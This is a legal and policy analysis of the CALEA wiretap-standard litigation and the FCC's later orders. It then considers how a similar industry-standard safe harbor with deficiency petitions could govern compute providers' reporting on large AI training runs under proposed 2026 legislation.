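The court did not apply its cost objection to location or packet-mode delivery. Tatel wrote that because the industry had included both in the J-Standard, the flaws in the FCC's cost analysis did not affect them. The cost test therefore applied to features the FCC had added but not to those the companies had accepted in committee.

This is defensible because the cost factors in section 107 apply to the FCC's rules, not to an industry committee. Companies that expect to pay for a feature also have good reason to reject one that costs too much, so their agreement is some evidence that the price is tolerable.

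But it is weaker evidence than the court assumed. The companies had accepted location as a concession to the FBI, and three had formally objected to it. They could also pass costs on to residential customers, whom Congress had wanted to protect and who had no vote in the committee. The FCC had also done more than leave location alone. It wrote that "we mandate a location capability" and set a deadline. Nobody had published a price for location or packet-mode delivery. The manufacturers' estimates give one total for the whole core standard, so there was no way to tell whether either feature was cheap.

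The same asymmetry affected the requirement to identify a deficiency. The location feature identified a cell tower, not a telephone number, so it fit the J-Standard's definition of "origin" no better than a hold signal did. But because the FCC was keeping the feature rather than adding it, the court did not ask the agency to explain what was wrong with the definition.

A feature that the FBI won in committee was therefore much safer than one it won at the FCC. Privacy groups that objected after the committee had finished were at a disadvantage, because they had to ask the FCC to remove something the industry had already approved. The challengers could still argue that the two features exceeded the Act or violated privacy, and the court considered both arguments before rejecting them.

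### What the court left undecided

The court returned the four punch list items to the FCC so that it could try to justify them. "Perhaps the Commission can satisfactorily explain" how the Act covers them, Tatel wrote. People sometimes describe the ruling as a finding that the items were illegal, but the court did not decide that. The FCC noted in 2002 that the court had not reached the question of whether CALEA could support the FCC's interpretation. It then required all four items again with a fuller explanation.

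The court also did not say what "cost-effective" means or how large an increase would be too large. It did not decide whether police need a Title III order to receive every digit dialed during a call. It accepted that police need more than a pen register order to get a cell tower's location, but did not say what kind of order would be enough.

The four requirements had no legal force in the meantime, so the challengers gained time and a chance to argue their case again, but they did not get the definition of call-identifying information they had asked for.

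### Review since *Loper Bright*

A court today could not uphold the FCC's reading of CALEA just because it was permissible. The Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), and judges must now decide for themselves which reading of a statute is best, even when the text is ambiguous. They can still draw on the agency's view, especially if the agency adopted it soon after the law passed and has held it consistently.

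Finding that the definition was ambiguous would therefore be the start of the court's work. It would have to decide whether a busy signal identifies the termination of a communication. It might well split the items up:

- A telephone number dialed through a calling-card service fits "destination" quite naturally.
- A signal that the suspect has forwarded a call has a fair claim to show its "direction".
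- Hold signals and busy tones would be the hardest to defend, for the reasons given above.

The J-Standard's definitions might also count for more than they did in 2000. A judge looking for the best reading of the statute could treat them as evidence of how people in the trade used the words, though they are still not evidence of what members of Congress intended. The companies that wrote them had money at stake, so a judge should not give them too much weight.

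Congress can still give an agency discretion. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) categorizes the ways of doing so that the Supreme Court mentioned. Congress may tell an agency to define a particular term, let it fill in the details of a scheme, or use a flexible word such as "reasonable". The Chamber is a business lobby that wants these categories kept narrow, but they are useful for analyzing section 107.

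A court would probably define call-identifying information itself, because Section 107 does not assign that task to the FCC. The section does let the FCC set technical requirements, such as how many seconds a carrier has to deliver a message. The FCC would also have a good argument for some latitude in applying the flexible phrases "cost-effective" and "reasonably available." The FBI and the industry would then argue over the definition in court, where the FCC's opinion would be one piece of evidence, while the FCC would still decide most engineering and cost disputes.

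Courts have not agreed on where to draw this line. In a 2025 case about overtime pay for federal employees, the Federal Circuit, with four judges dissenting, treated written approval as a detail that an agency could require, although the statute did not mention writing. The Eighth Circuit took a stricter view in a tax case the same year, rejecting the government's claim that the statute gave it discretion. In *Wireless Internet Serv. Providers Ass'n v. FCC*, a case about the FCC's rules on internet access, the Sixth Circuit judges said that they "no longer afford deference to the FCC's reading of the statute", unlike the D.C. Circuit in earlier cases.

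The D.C. Circuit has been more generous to the FCC. EPIC's *DC Circuit Affirms FCC Privacy Authorities in Location Data Action Against Sprint/T-Mobile* (2025) reported that on August 15, 2025, exactly 25 years after the CALEA ruling, the court unanimously upheld penalties against the two companies for failing to protect customers' location data. Congress had capped the penalty for a single continuing violation at $1 million, before inflation. The FCC imposed more than $92 million in total by counting each outside company with access to the data as a separate violation, and the court found this reasonable. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce calls the decision *Chevron* under a new name. The docket for the Supreme Court's *Sprint Corporation v. Federal Communications Commission* (2026) shows that the companies' request for review reached the justices in June 2026. If other panels follow this approach,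 the FCC might get more room to interpret CALEA than *Loper Bright* seems to allow.

The court's grounds for striking down the punch list items would be much the same today, because they did not depend on *Chevron*. The Congressional Research Service's *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo and the Future of Agency Interpretations* explains that even when Congress has given an agency discretion, courts must check that the agency has stayed within its limits and engaged in reasoned decision-making. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation, an advocacy group, drew the same lesson from another 2025 case about the FCC. An agency would still lose if it said only that a 30 percent increase was "not so exorbitant", or if it changed an industry standard without saying what was deficient about it. However, a petitioner could now try to prove the deficiency by persuading the judges that the industry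 had misread the Act.

The ruling on location is probably safe as well. The Supreme Court said that earlier decisions upholding specific agency actions remain valid precedents even if they relied on *Chevron*. That protects the decision to keep cell-tower location, but not the four punch list items, because the court in 2000 never held them lawful. The extent of this protection is uncertain, and *A New Age Dawns on First Street* (Mulvey and Pepson, 2026) lists it among the questions that *Loper Bright* left open.

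The FCC's view of CALEA has become less stable. In January 2025 it ruled that the section on activating wiretaps required carriers to secure their entire networks against intruders. In November, after a change of administration, it withdrew that ruling as an "erroneously broad reading". *Protecting the Nation's Communications Systems From Cybersecurity Threats* (2025), which announced the withdrawal, also described the definition of call-identifying information as "narrow". That remark was about passwords and corporate computer systems, so it has little bearing on hold signals, but a carrier fighting a new punch list would certainly quote it. The reversal also gives judges a reason to put less weight on whatever reading the FCC adopts next.

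## What happened to the standard after the ruling

In April 2002, almost 20 months after the ruling, the FCC again required carriers to provide all four vacated punch list items. Much of the engineering was already done. J-STD-025-A, a revision of the J-Standard published in May 2000, three months before the ruling, contained the changes the FCC had ordered in 1999. Five manufacturers had built all six required items into a single software upgrade.

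### New definitions for the four terms

The court had objected that the FCC departed from the industry's definitions without saying what was wrong with them. The FCC now said that the J-Standard confused the ends of a call with the telephone numbers that identify them. Its own definitions, which appear in the order's summary in the Federal Register (2002), refer to people and places:

- An origin is the party who starts a call, or the place where it starts.
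- A destination is the party or place the caller is trying to reach.
- A direction is the party or place to which the network redirects a call, or from which the call came.
- A termination is the party or place at the end of a communication path.

The argument over most of the disputed signals depends on the word "path". Suppose Adams, the surveillance subject, puts Baker on hold to answer Clark. The FCC pointed to a diagram in the J-Standard itself, in which the held party's path ends at the subject's switch instead of his telephone. Baker's connection then has a new termination, which the hold message reports. If Adams calls a busy line, his path ends at the equipment that produces the busy tone, so the tone also identifies a termination.

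This gave the court a single idea that covers answered calls, holds and busy tones. The usage is still odd, since few people would say their call terminated at a tone generator. The FCC also had to show that an unanswered call is a "communication". The FCC asserted that a communication can take place without a conversation, but the published summary gives little argument for this.

The FCC had a better argument from history. Police with a pen register on an old analog line had received ringing tones, busy signals and hook flashes (quick presses of the hook to switch between calls). The FCC thought it implausible that Congress, which wanted to preserve wiretapping, had meant to give police less. But the same line also carried voices, so past access cannot by itself show which signals are call-identifying information. The FCC accepted this and said that a bank account number keyed in during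 a call is not call-identifying information.

Most commenters wanted the FCC to keep the industry's definitions. The FCC replied that "rulemaking by head count" would be arbitrary, and that deferring to the industry would defeat the purpose of letting people challenge its standards. It also rejected the definitions proposed by the Justice Department and the FBI, because engineers could not turn them into network features.

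The challengers had argued in court that CALEA could not reasonably require capabilities police had no power to use. The USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 weakened this argument by extending pen registers to "dialing, routing, addressing, or signaling information", which gave police clearer authority to receive such signals. However, the 2001 law is poor evidence of what Congress meant when it passed CALEA in 1994.

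### Cost and privacy the second time

The FCC's test for whether a feature was cost-effective was now to compare the ways of getting the same information and choose the cheapest. For three of the four items, nobody had proposed another way to get all the information, so the FCC had nothing to compare. It looked instead at what would reduce the cost to carriers. The government was reimbursing some carriers and buying software from manufacturers on carriers' behalf, many carriers could wait for a routine upgrade, and carriers could charge police for each surveillance order.

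The FCC also argued that leaving out one feature might save carriers nothing, because manufacturers sold all six together. This was probably true, but manufacturers had bundled them after the FCC required them in the order that the court partly vacated, so the FCC was relying in part on the effects of its own decision.

Its calculation for customers was more convincing. If companies passed on the whole $277 million that manufacturers expected to earn from the four items, each wireless subscriber would pay a one-time charge of about $1.45, and each residential landline customer about $1.20. These figures leave out some of the carriers' own costs, but even if the true cost were five times as high, the charge would be only about $6 to $7.

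The FCC still did not say how large an increase would be too large. It said it would not accept or reject a feature based on a cost-benefit analysis alone, because Congress had already weighed costs against benefits when it wrote the four capability requirements. Almost any feature looks cheap when a company can spread its cost over millions of customers, so this test would also rule out few features.

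On dialed digit extraction, the FCC conceded in the Federal Register summary that no technology appeared able to separate telephone numbers from private digits. It again refused to make police go to the long-distance company or decode the tones themselves. It now also argued that going to the long-distance company would miss the timing requirement in section 103, and that having police decode the tones would shift the carrier's duty to protect privacy onto them.

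As a safeguard, the FCC then required that carriers be able to switch digit extraction on and off separately from the other features. If a judge allows police to receive hold messages but not digits, the carrier can turn off digit extraction and deliver the rest. This protects a customer only when a court order limits what police may receive, and the FCC left it to the courts to decide which kind of order police needed.

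The court's ruling therefore changed the FCC's reasons much more than the outcome. Carriers still had to provide the same six items, plus the on-off switch. They also got nine more months, because the FCC had suspended the September 2001 deadline for all six and now set a new one of June 30, 2002, less than three months away. The FCC had earlier expected to give carriers six months, but said they had known since October 2000 what it was considering. Carriers could still apply for extensions, and most of those already granted covered the punch list as well.

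### Which court order reaches the digits

Courts have disagreed about whether investigators may collect all post-cut-through digits under a pen register order, a question the FCC left to them. In 2006 Stephen Smith, a federal magistrate judge in Houston, refused to allow it because the pen register law does not let investigators collect content. In 2007 Joan Azrack, a magistrate judge in Brooklyn, also refused and held that collecting the digits this way would violate the Fourth Amendment.

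The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court of Review sided with the government in *In re Certified Question of Law* (2016). It held that a pen register order could cover all the digits if no reasonably available technology could separate out the private ones, as long as the government used those only in rare emergencies. That court hears only foreign intelligence cases, so its decision does not bind judges in ordinary criminal investigations. A carrier may therefore have to deliver the digits under one pen register order and withhold them under another, which the on-off switch allows.

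### Packet-mode communications

In 1999 the FCC had temporarily let carriers give law enforcement whole data packets and asked TIA to look for a way to protect their contents. TIA convened technical experts, who considered how carriers could provide data under several packet technologies, which structure and carry it differently. The experts finished their report on August 30, 2000, and TIA sent its own report to the FCC on September 29.

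The FCC did not follow up with a permanent rule. In 2002 or later, TIA still said on its website that the industry was waiting for the FCC to comment or act on the report. The FCC had extended the deadline for packet delivery only from September 30 to November 19, 2001, and saw no need for a longer general extension because few carriers used packet technology. Carriers that did use it had to comply, or apply for more time, before anyone had solved the privacy problem.

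Carriers commonly received individual extensions for the rest of the standard. According to the Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General, about 1,000 carriers had preliminary extensions by November 2000. The FCC then extended the deadlines for various groups of carriers to June, September and December 2001 and to March 2002. Many later got until June 2004, and some applied for another two years.

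The FBI supported many of these extension requests. Under its "flexible deployment" program, a carrier told the bureau when it planned to upgrade each switch and how much surveillance it had recently carried out. The FBI backed an extension if it would not delay upgrades in areas with many wiretaps. This was a sensible way to set priorities, but it weakens the FBI's later complaint that extensions had delayed the law's implementation.

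### Broadband and internet telephony

In March 2004 the Justice Department, the FBI and the Drug Enforcement Administration asked the FCC to settle how CALEA applied to newer services. In August 2005 the FCC extended it to companies providing broadband internet access over their own facilities, and to internet telephone services that connect to the ordinary telephone network. Congress had excluded "information services", but had let the FCC cover a service that replaces a substantial portion of local telephone service. A federal appeals court upheld the extension in June 2006, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act*.

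The agencies considered the existing packet standards deficient. But when the FCC asked for comments, nobody named a specific deficiency, and no agency had filed a deficiency petition. In *Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act and Broadband Access and Services* (2006), the FCC quoted the 2000 ruling's warning about weakening the industry's role and declined to intervene. The ruling arguably influenced this decision more than it influenced the punch list.

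The FCC expected standards bodies, working with police and others, to decide what counts as call-identifying information on a broadband network and when it is "reasonably available". Engineers on TR45.2 had struggled with the same legal questions in the 1990s. The FCC also declined to say which organizations could write a safe harbor standard, although it had observed that any group could apparently publish requirements and claim that they qualified. An approved list would have been hard to keep current with so many technologies and standards bodies, but without one a company could not be certain that a court would accept the standard it followed.

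The FCC gave all of these companies until May 14, 2007, to comply and refused to make the deadline depend on whether standards were finished. It also ruled that carriers could no longer get extensions for equipment installed on or after October 25, 1998, which included most packet equipment. A carrier facing "significant difficulty or expense" could ask the FCC to shift the cost to the Justice Department, but applying would not postpone the deadline.

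Standards for internet telephony were complete or nearly so, but the FCC acknowledged that nobody had yet developed them for some newer broadband technologies. A company using one of these might have to comply without a safe harbor. It could hire a "trusted third party", an outside firm that runs wiretaps for carriers, but the company remained responsible for any mistakes.

### The 2007 petition

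The industry had meanwhile published another version of the standard, J-STD-025-B, in 2003. The FBI raised objections while the committees were drafting it, according to *DoJ Files Deficiency Petition with FCC over J-STD-025B* (2007), a blog post on the dispute. Four years later, on May 15, 2007, the Justice Department, the FBI and the Drug Enforcement Administration filed a deficiency petition. It concerned CDMA2000, a technology some wireless carriers used to carry data. The FCC's *Pleading Cycle Extended in the Matter of Petition for Expedited Rulemaking* (2007) lists what the agencies wanted:

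- reports on packet activity;
- more precise location of a handset at the start and end of a communication;
- standards for the service's security, performance and reliability;
- time stamps.

They asked that carriers have 12 months to comply after a final order. A critic writing for CircleID (2007) argued that packet activity reports would reveal people's use of online applications, and that CALEA covered only their access to the network. The dispute resembled the earlier one over hold messages and busy tones, but a record of someone's internet activity could reveal far more.

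The FCC said it wanted to decide quickly and set a final comment date of September 25, 2007, but it apparently never ruled on the petition. The docket was not among the 2,057 inactive proceedings listed in the FCC's *Consumer and Governmental Affairs Bureau Seeks Comment on Termination of Certain Proceedings* (2025). Its absence does not prove that it is still open, since the FCC could have closed it earlier or the agencies could have withdrawn the petition. Under the policy described in the FCC's *Termination of Dormant Proceedings* (2014), staff should not close a docket as dormant while a petition on the merits is pending, unless the parties agree.

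Congress had set no deadline for deciding deficiency petitions, and this time the delay favored the carriers, who could keep relying on J-STD-025-B while the police waited. The industry may have later met part of the agencies' request for better location data. The catalog entry for TIA's *Lawfully Authorized Electronic Surveillance* (1997), the original J-Standard, lists a 2013 addendum to J-STD-025-B about including base station or subnet information in location reports, though this may be less precise than what the agencies wanted.

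### What worked by 2006

In March 2006 the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General published an audit of how well CALEA was working. The office interviewed police, carriers, advocacy groups and officials at the FBI and FCC, and mailed a survey to a sample of 1,396 law enforcement officials. Only 82 agencies replied that they carried out electronic surveillance, so the survey is better evidence of what some users experienced than of how common each experience was.

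The government had spent over $450 million, mostly on software licenses. The FBI estimated how many switches had the software turned on:

| Type of switch | Share with CALEA software active |
|---|---|
| Landline | 10 to 20 percent |
| Wireless, from before 1995 | About 50 percent |
| Wireless, from after 1995 | About 90 percent |

The auditors could not vouch for these estimates, because carriers did not have to report how many of their switches complied.

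Where the software was running, police called the new features extremely beneficial and said carriers could start wiretaps much faster. Previously, someone from the carrier and someone from the police had to be at the switch, but a carrier could now set up taps across its network from one central location.

The main complaint was price. Police paid about $250 for a traditional wiretap and about $2,200 for one with CALEA features. Some agencies said they could not afford as many CALEA wiretaps as they wanted and used traditional ones instead. At one landline carrier, less than 1 percent of the intercept orders from 2002 to 2004 required CALEA features. High fees and missing features probably held down demand, so the low share does not show that police had no use for CALEA features.

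Criminals had also moved to other technologies. In 2004, 88 percent of the wiretaps that judges authorized involved portable devices. The FBI gave the auditors 23 examples of failed intercepts, and none involved a landline. In an FBI survey of 120 people at police conferences and training sessions, 49 percent said criminals used wireless phones to evade surveillance and 42 percent named the internet. Only 21 percent named telephone company features, a category that seems to include call forwarding and three-way calling.

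The Inspector General wrote that the first standards took ten years to develop and implement because of litigation over what police could require, and that these delays were the main reason landline work was unfinished. The litigation explains the delays up to 2002 better than those afterward, because the J-Standard's core features had existed since 1997 and the FCC settled the punch list in 2002.

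By 2006, money was at least as important to compliance as the standard. The FBI had paid for software licenses but not for turning the software on. It believed that agreements with four landline carriers would make roughly 90 percent of landline switches compliant. Two agreed for a total of $4.5 million, but another asked for $170 million when only about $45 million remained. The law treated equipment from before 1995 as compliant until the government paid to upgrade it, so the FBI could not force these carriers to upgrade it without paying. The FBI had never sought an enforcement order against any carrier.

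### From enactment to working wiretaps

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| October 1994 | Congress passes CALEA. |
| December 1997 | The industry publishes the J-Standard. |
| October 1998 | The original deadline passes after the FCC postpones it to June 2000. |
| August 1999 | The FCC adds six punch list items. |
| May 2000 | The industry publishes J-STD-025-A. |
| June 2000 | The core standard comes due, but most carriers that asked for more time get until March 2001. |
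| August 2000 | The appeals court vacates four of the six items. |
| November 2001 | Packet delivery comes due. |
| April 2002 | The FCC reinstates the four items. |
| June 2002 | All six items come due, though many carriers have or later get extensions. |
| 2003 | The industry publishes J-STD-025-B. |
| March 2006 | The Inspector General reports that most newer wireless switches have working software and most landline switches do not. |
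| May 2007 | Broadband and internet telephone companies must comply. |

Wireless carriers with newer equipment had mostly working systems within about eleven years of CALEA's passage. The software was still largely switched off on landlines, which most people used when Congress wrote the law.

### Intruders in the wiretap systems

In 2024 U.S. officials disclosed that hackers linked to China had broken into several American carriers, reportedly reaching the systems used for court-ordered wiretaps. The FCC responded with its January 2025 ruling on network security, which it reversed that November. Along with the ruling, it had proposed rules requiring companies to write security plans and certify them every year, according to the National Law Review. TLP's *FCC Releases Adopted Order on Reconsideration Rescinding the CALEA Declaratory Ruling* (2025) reported that the FCC withdrew these too.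 The reversal apparently still stands in late 2026, and it leaves in place the FCC's older rules on who may activate a tap. The J-Standard mainly describes how a carrier delivers information to the police, so a company could follow it exactly and qualify for the safe harbor while leaving a weakness elsewhere in its network that let an intruder reach the wiretap system. Section 103 does require carriers to protect communications that police have no authority to intercept, but testing whether a switch sends the right messages to police will not show whether anyone else can get into the wiretap system.

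## How a safe harbor for compute providers would work

As of late 2026, no American law requires compute providers to be able to tell the government which customers are training very large AI models, or to be able to stop those customers. Congress could copy CALEA's arrangement, but it would need all six parts: a statute that names the required functions, a standards body, a safe harbor, a deficiency petition, an agency to decide the petition, and a court to review the agency's decision. Rough versions of some of these parts exist.

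### The functions a statute could name

Section 103 of CALEA named four functions. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, proposed four roles for compute providers that could fill the same place in a new law. For each one, a standard would have to settle details that a legislature would probably leave out:

- Providers would protect AI models and customers' data from theft. The standard would say which physical and network safeguards count as enough.
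- They would keep records of who used how much computing power. The standard would list the measurements, the customers they cover and how long providers keep them.
- They would verify customers' identities and some facts about their work. The standard would say which documents to check and how accurate any technical test has to be.
- They would cut off customers who broke the rules. The standard would say how fast a provider must be able to stop a job, and whether it must save the customer's progress in case the order was a mistake.

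Providers already hold much of the necessary information. According to Heim and colleagues, providers have billing records and basic technical data on how customers use their chips. This information is probably enough to develop ways to tell whether a customer is training a model or running a finished one, and to estimate how much computation the customer is using. It does not show what data a customer trained on, or whether the customer tested the model for dangerous abilities. To learn that, a provider would currently need direct access to the customer's code and data.

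Cloud companies bill by the chip-hour, the use of one chip for one hour. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) points out that chip-hours can be converted into a total number of operations, the usual measure of how much computation went into a model. Suppose a chip can do 10^15 operations a second and the customer's software uses 40 percent of that capacity. The chip then does about 1.4 × 10^18 operations an hour, so a model that takes 10^26 operations needs roughly 69 million chip-hours, or 29 days on 100,000 chips. But the provider may have to estimate the percentage. If it assumes 40 percent and the real figure is 20 percent, the customer has done only half as many operations as the provider calculates. A standard would need to specify which percentage to assume, or how to measure it.

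*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) gives a more concrete idea of what the records could look like. It proposes that AI companies log each workload's type, user, chip model and chip-hours, along with the AI model and data involved. A company that only rents out chips could record the user, chip model and chip-hours, but it would have to infer the workload type and usually would not know the AI model or data.

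A new law should not copy CALEA's exclusion of private networks. Some leading AI companies train models in their own data centers, and a law limited to rented computing power would not cover them. Heim and colleagues argue that an AI company should not be able to avoid the rules by calling its computing internal.

### The Commerce Department's 2024 proposal

The closest the government has come to imposing such duties is a rule the Commerce Department proposed in January 2024. It would have required American cloud companies to verify the identities of their foreign customers and report some of those customers' AI training. *Compute Monitoring* (Lu, 2025) describes the reporting duty as covering training runs for large models whose abilities could be used in malicious cyber activity. The provider would have reported the customer's name, address, means of payment, email addresses, telephone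 numbers and IP addresses.

The identity details are easy to turn into a specification. The trigger is harder, because a provider can count chip-hours but cannot tell from them whether a model will be good at hacking. The department left the Secretary of Commerce to decide which models had the relevant abilities and did not say how, which makes the instruction vaguer than CALEA's "call-identifying information".

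Commerce also offered an exemption to a provider with an approved program for preventing abuse of its services. This resembles a safe harbor because a company could avoid the detailed rules by following good practice, but the government would have judged each company's program. Under section 107 of CALEA, the industry writes one public standard, and a carrier that follows it does not need permission. A large provider with a compliance department could probably have handled the government's review, but a small one might have been left waiting for an answer, as Iridium was.

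The proposal has apparently never become a final rule, and Lu still called it a draft in fall 2025. It lost part of its legal basis in January 2025, when President Trump revoked the 2023 executive order behind the AI reporting duty. The department had also relied on an order from Trump's first term, so it may still be able to require identity checks without the AI reports.

### What Congress is considering

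Of the 2026 bills and plans described below, only the Cloud Security Act deals directly with compute providers. Representatives Josh Gottheimer and John Moolenaar introduced it in June in response to Chinese companies' ability to rent chips that export controls stop them from buying. According to IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026), the bill would let cloud companies report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department. Gottheimer said this would give companies "the legal clarity they need". Because the bill would permit reporting but not require it, companies would not need a safe harbor to show that they had complied.

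The FRONTIER Act, the most detailed bill, has six House sponsors from both parties. The House referred it to two committees on July 23, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). The bill imposes duties on developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, the larger developers would have to publish a safety framework and undergo a yearly audit. The very largest would also have to hire a licensed outside organization to assess their safety measures continuously.

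The FRONTIER Act would nearly reverse CALEA's order of work. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would have 180 days to write the minimum requirements for the frameworks. Developers would also have to incorporate widely accepted industry practices, but following those practices would not count as compliance. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend work on a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The company renting out the chips might be best placed to carry out such an order, but the summary lists no duties for that company.

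An earlier House draft, the Great American AI Act, relied more on standards. It would have established the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that tests AI models, in law, with $100 million a year. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, CAISI would write voluntary guidelines and standards for AI security and license the outside auditors. The draft gives compute providers no duties either, though it asks Congress's audit office for a report on the security of model weights and data centers.

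Other proposals are less developed:

- In September, senators discussed making AI developers take reasonable steps to prevent catastrophic harm. The commerce secretary could have asked for proof, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). The talks had stalled by the end of the month, as Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, reported.
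- Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, released a framework in October that gives the federal government a role in testing, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026).
- Another October bill would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) write guidance on stopping foreign rivals from copying American models through their outputs. Johnson (2026), in *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*, described it.

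In November, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, outlined five principles for possible legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026): risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in AI companies, speed limits on AI systems that improve themselves, and pacing the frontier of AI. None of the five covers compute providers or an industry standards body. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes a "chilly reception outside Anthropic" for the plan. Its chances may improve in January, when Democrats take control of Congress, but *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) notes that the White House might still resist.

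The administration has so far preferred agreements with companies. In September, President Trump and six AI firms signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) described the accord as voluntary. A company that breaks a voluntary promise faces no legal penalty, so it has nothing to gain from a safe harbor.

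A safe harbor would be most useful for the Senate's duty of care, because "reasonable steps" is as general as anything in section 103 and a company would want to know in advance which steps count. The senators were discussing developers, but Congress could word a duty for compute providers the same way.

### Who would write, judge and review the standard

CAISI is the obvious government candidate to help write a standard because it is part of NIST and already develops methods for evaluating AI systems. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, points out that CAISI has no legal authority to regulate, and recommends that it supply shared methods while other officials handle licensing and enforcement. According to the Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a developer's policy blueprint from June also proposed strengthening CAISI, but mainly so it could evaluate models and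 measure how far AI can improve itself. Neither task would help much in deciding what a cloud company should record about its customers.

Compute providers seem to have no equivalent of TR45.2, the telephone industry's drafting committee. This may matter less than it appears, since the paging companies relied on their trade association instead, and a handful of large cloud companies could form a committee quickly. Several of these cloud companies also build AI models or have close partnerships with companies that do, so they would be writing rules for themselves and their partners.

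Congress would have to create the safe harbor, and the standard would have to be published so that companies could rely on it and outsiders could challenge it. Recent practice does not guarantee publication. The White House finalized a voluntary framework for testing AI models in August 2026 but had still not released it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

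Publishing the standard is more awkward for compute than it was for telephones. If the standard requires providers to report customers who use more than a certain number of chip-hours, a customer who wants to stay hidden can use slightly fewer or split the work among several accounts. Egan and Heim think providers would need to cooperate with each other and with the government to limit this kind of evasion. One compromise would be to publish what providers must report but keep some detection methods confidential and have an independent body check those methods. But critics would then find it harder to show that the confidential methods were deficient.

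None of the summaries of the 2026 bills mentions anything like CALEA's deficiency petition. People could comment when the Under Secretary proposed rules under the FRONTIER Act. General administrative law also lets anyone ask an agency to change a rule, but the agency has wide freedom to refuse. Section 107 was more useful because it let outsiders bring a specific complaint to a specific agency. Even so, the FCC apparently never ruled on the Justice Department's 2007 petition, so a new law should include a deadline for ruling on petitions.

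Choosing an agency to decide deficiency petitions is a bigger problem. Under CALEA, the FBI wanted the information and the FCC decided whether the standard should provide it. Under the 2026 bills, the Commerce Department would write the rules and receive reports from developers and, under the Cloud Security Act, from cloud companies. If Congress also had it decide deficiency petitions, the department could end up ruling on its own request for more data. Congress could avoid this by sending petitions to an independent commission, but no existing commission has obvious expertise in AI computing.

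A court is the easiest part of the safe harbor to supply, because the FRONTIER Act would send disputes over emergency orders to the federal trial court in Washington, with appeals to the D.C. Circuit, which decided the J-Standard case. Under *Loper Bright*, the judges would probably have to define a vague term such as "workload" themselves, even though that term has a shorter legal history than "telephone number".

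### No earlier access to measure against

When the FBI called the J-Standard deficient, it could compare the standard with what police used to get from an analog line. The comparison worked badly for conference calls, but it limited the argument because each side had to explain how a feature related to past access.

The government has never had routine access to records of who is training which AI models. An agency therefore could not complain that a weak standard takes away access it used to have, and a provider could describe almost any report as an expansion of government power. Whether a standard was "deficient" would depend entirely on what Congress wrote into the law.

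The simplest substitute is a compute threshold, such as the 10^26 training operations used in the FRONTIER Act and California's law on frontier AI. If providers had written a standard in 2024 that required them to report every customer who passed that threshold, and all of them had followed it perfectly, by late 2026 it would have missed much of what the government presumably wanted to see. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, disclosed that Anthropic had used fewer than 10^26 operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier.

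Whether that standard is deficient depends on what Congress was trying to do. It works if the aim was to have very large training runs reported, but it fails badly if the aim was to show the government who is building the most capable models. A telephone regulator could at least have looked at past practice to choose between the two readings.

The threshold still has some use despite the disclosure. A commenter on *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a discussion on the forum LessWrong, noted that Anthropic had said "most" models, so its largest could still be above the threshold. The number of models above it may also rise quickly. JD Supra, a legal publisher, cited a projection of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by the beginning of 2030. But many capable models could still fall below the threshold as developers learn to do more with less computation.

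The FRONTIER Act handles this poorly. Its summary says that the Under Secretary could increase the compute threshold by rule but does not mention lowering it. The drafters were apparently worried about covering too many developers. A law about developers can partly avoid the problem, because a single model above the threshold makes a company a frontier developer. That does not help a compute provider that looks at one job at a time.

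A better measure of ability might not help providers either. Kaplan was responding to a proposal from OpenAI's chief scientist that AI companies pace themselves partly by pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before the later stages of its training. Kaplan thinks loss has drawbacks as a limit, but even if it had none, a cloud company could not determine it from billing records, so the developer would have to disclose it.

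Congress could deal with much of this by separating the question of how large a training run the government should know about from the question of how to find such runs. The size threshold is a policy choice and needs regular revision, as Egan and Heim recommended in 2023. Finding the runs above it is an engineering problem that an industry committee could reasonably solve. The law could then define a standard as deficient if it detects too few of those runs, for example fewer than 95 percent in an independent test.

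Such a target is useful only if someone can measure performance against it. Dean and Larsen think their basic logging method would not withstand companies determined to cheat, but that extra auditing could hold the error to about 6 percent. That figure is an estimate, since nobody has yet run the scheme at scale. But a regulator could check it, and it would give a petitioner something more definite to argue about than the meaning of "termination".

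### An invented example

Everything in this example is made up, including the law and the prices. Suppose Congress passes a law that every month requires compute providers to report any "workload-identifying information reasonably available to the provider". The law defines this as information that identifies a workload's customer, type or size. The law also has a safe harbor and a deficiency petition like CALEA's, and an independent commission decides the petitions.

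The providers' association publishes a standard. For every account that uses more than 20 million chip-hours a year, a provider reports the account holder's name and the number of chip-hours, converted to those of one reference chip. Setting this up costs the industry $100 million. About 1,000 accounts exceed the threshold, and 40 of them are training large models. The others mostly run finished models for their users.

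A safety agency then petitions for three additions:

| Addition | Set-up price | Share of the original standard's price | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combine accounts that have the same owner | $6 million | 6% | Required, within limits |
| Say whether each account is training a model | $25 million | 25% | Sent back for more evidence |
| Describe the training data | $90 million | 90% | Rejected |

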